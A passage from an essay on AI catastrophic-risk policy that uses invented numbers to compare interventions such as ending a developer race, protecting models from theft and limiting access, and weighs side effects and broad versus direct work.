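Protecting the models makes every security cut harmless, whatever the reason for it, and prevents nine tenths of the leaks. Ending the race prevents only three quarters, because 10% of companies in the example would cut security even without rivals. Halving the chance that a leak ends in catastrophe does the least here, because it removes only about half of the harm from leaks. Even if better defences also halved the risk from attackers without a leaked model, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 0.48%.

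The largest cause is not necessarily the best place to act. Leaks contribute the most in this example, since removing every leak would lower the risk by 0.76 points, but no company can rule them out. A risk's contribution measures the effect of removing it completely. Someone with a budget needs to know how much of it they can remove, how likely they are to succeed, and what it would cost. With more invented numbers, the comparison might be:

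| Measure | Reduction if it works | Chance that it works | Cost | Expected reduction per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the race | 0.57 points | 10% | $100 million | 0.057 points |
| Protect the models | 0.68 points | 50% | $500 million | 0.068 points |
| Halve the harm from leaks | 0.40 points | 40% | $200 million | 0.080 points |

The measure with the smallest effect is now the best value. *A critique of The Precipice* describes a framework that effective altruists often use for this kind of comparison, which asks how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually choose the cheapest and easiest improvements.

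The ranking changes again if a measure reduces several risks. Suppose ending the race would also lower the chance of losing control of an AI system by 1 percentage point. The expected benefit of trying to end the race would then rise to 0.157 points per $100 million, almost twice that of halving the harm from leaks. But if the chance of ending the race were 5% instead of 10%, the two would be about equal. So the choice depends heavily on how much racing adds to other risks and on the chance of ending it, neither of which is well known.

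An agreement to end the race would also prevent less risk the longer it took to negotiate. If the 0.96% risk were spread evenly over ten years and negotiations took six, the agreement would prevent about 0.23 percentage points of risk instead of 0.57.

We can't add the reductions together, because the measures overlap. Once the leak probability is 2% whatever the company spends, ending the race prevents nothing more through this chain, and halving the harm from leaks prevents only another 0.04 points. Paying for more than one measure may still be sensible, because any of them could fail. If protecting the models had an even chance of failing completely, ending the race would still prevent 0.29 points on average.

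### When a remedy adds to another risk

Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues advise developers not to publish their most powerful models and to control who can use them. They also warn that AI could help a small group keep power permanently, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Limits on access could contribute to this outcome because the companies that own the best models and the governments they work with would gain an advantage over everyone else. Opposition parties, journalists and smaller countries might have no comparable systems to resist them with.

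Suppose such limits would cut the risk of a misuse catastrophe from 0.96% to 0.56% but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 0.05 percentage points. On average, they would prevent eight misuse catastrophes for every dictatorship they caused. But if misuse would kill 10 million people and the dictatorship would rule all of humanity forever, the added risk of dictatorship could matter more. People who agree on both probabilities could still disagree about the limits because they value the distant future differently.

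Developers could reduce this side effect by restricting only the most dangerous abilities, such as detailed help with viruses, and leaving the rest of the model open to everyone. An independent body could use published criteria to decide who gets the restricted abilities, so that a company couldn't simply favour its allies. This would still exclude some people with good reasons for wanting access, and the body would itself become powerful.

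How a government ends a race between developers matters for the same reason. Merging them would put one organization in control of the technology, while requiring them all to pass the same security audit would not.

Direct technical work can have side effects too. If researchers make an AI system easier to control, companies may find it more useful and invest more in the race. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore prefer research that improves safety without improving general capabilities, such as work on detecting dangerous behaviour hidden inside a model.

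### Whether broad work spreads effort too thinly

Schools, courts, newspapers and wages all affect how well a society handles danger. Critics of broad work can object that a fund trying to improve all such things would have little effect on any of them. A $100 million budget split among 200 causes gives each only $500,000, and the fund would probably never find out which grants had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

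A single project can be a broad measure if it works through many paths. For example, a rule that set a minimum testing period for all developers could reduce misuse, accidents and loss of control. A fund can also ask for evidence of each step by which a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, as it would for any other claimed contribution, and then support only the few strongest projects.

This reply doesn't work as well for the broadest measures. The benefits of education that Beckstead had in mind are unforeseeable, so nobody can check them in advance. Education is worth paying for anyway, but governments already spend a great deal on it, so someone with a limited budget for preventing catastrophes should probably leave most of the funding to governments.

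### Whether direct work fails when conditions worsen

People who favour broad work object that direct measures can't keep up if the conditions around them keep getting worse. Suppose defenders halve the chance that a leak ends in catastrophe, which lowers the total risk to 0.56%. If the race then intensifies until the chance of a leak is 40%, the total risk rises to 0.92%, almost what it was before anyone acted.

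But without those defences, the risk would have been 1.72%. They now prevent 0.8 percentage points of risk, twice as much as before the race intensified. So a direct measure can become more valuable as conditions worsen, even while the total risk rises. The objection still shows that direct work may not be enough by itself, and that we can't judge a measure only by whether the risk rose or fell after it was adopted.

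The objection is stronger when worsening conditions undermine the measure. Protecting models from theft costs money, and a company in a race may be tempted to stop paying. In the example, protecting the models reduces the risk more than ending the race does only if the chance that the company abandons the protection is below one in six.

It therefore makes sense to prefer direct measures that a race can't easily undo. Better ventilation in public buildings would reduce the spread of an airborne disease no matter how AI companies behaved. A legal duty to protect models could also survive a race, but only if a company can't weaken it on its own. The current state laws allow a company to do that by rewriting its own safety framework.
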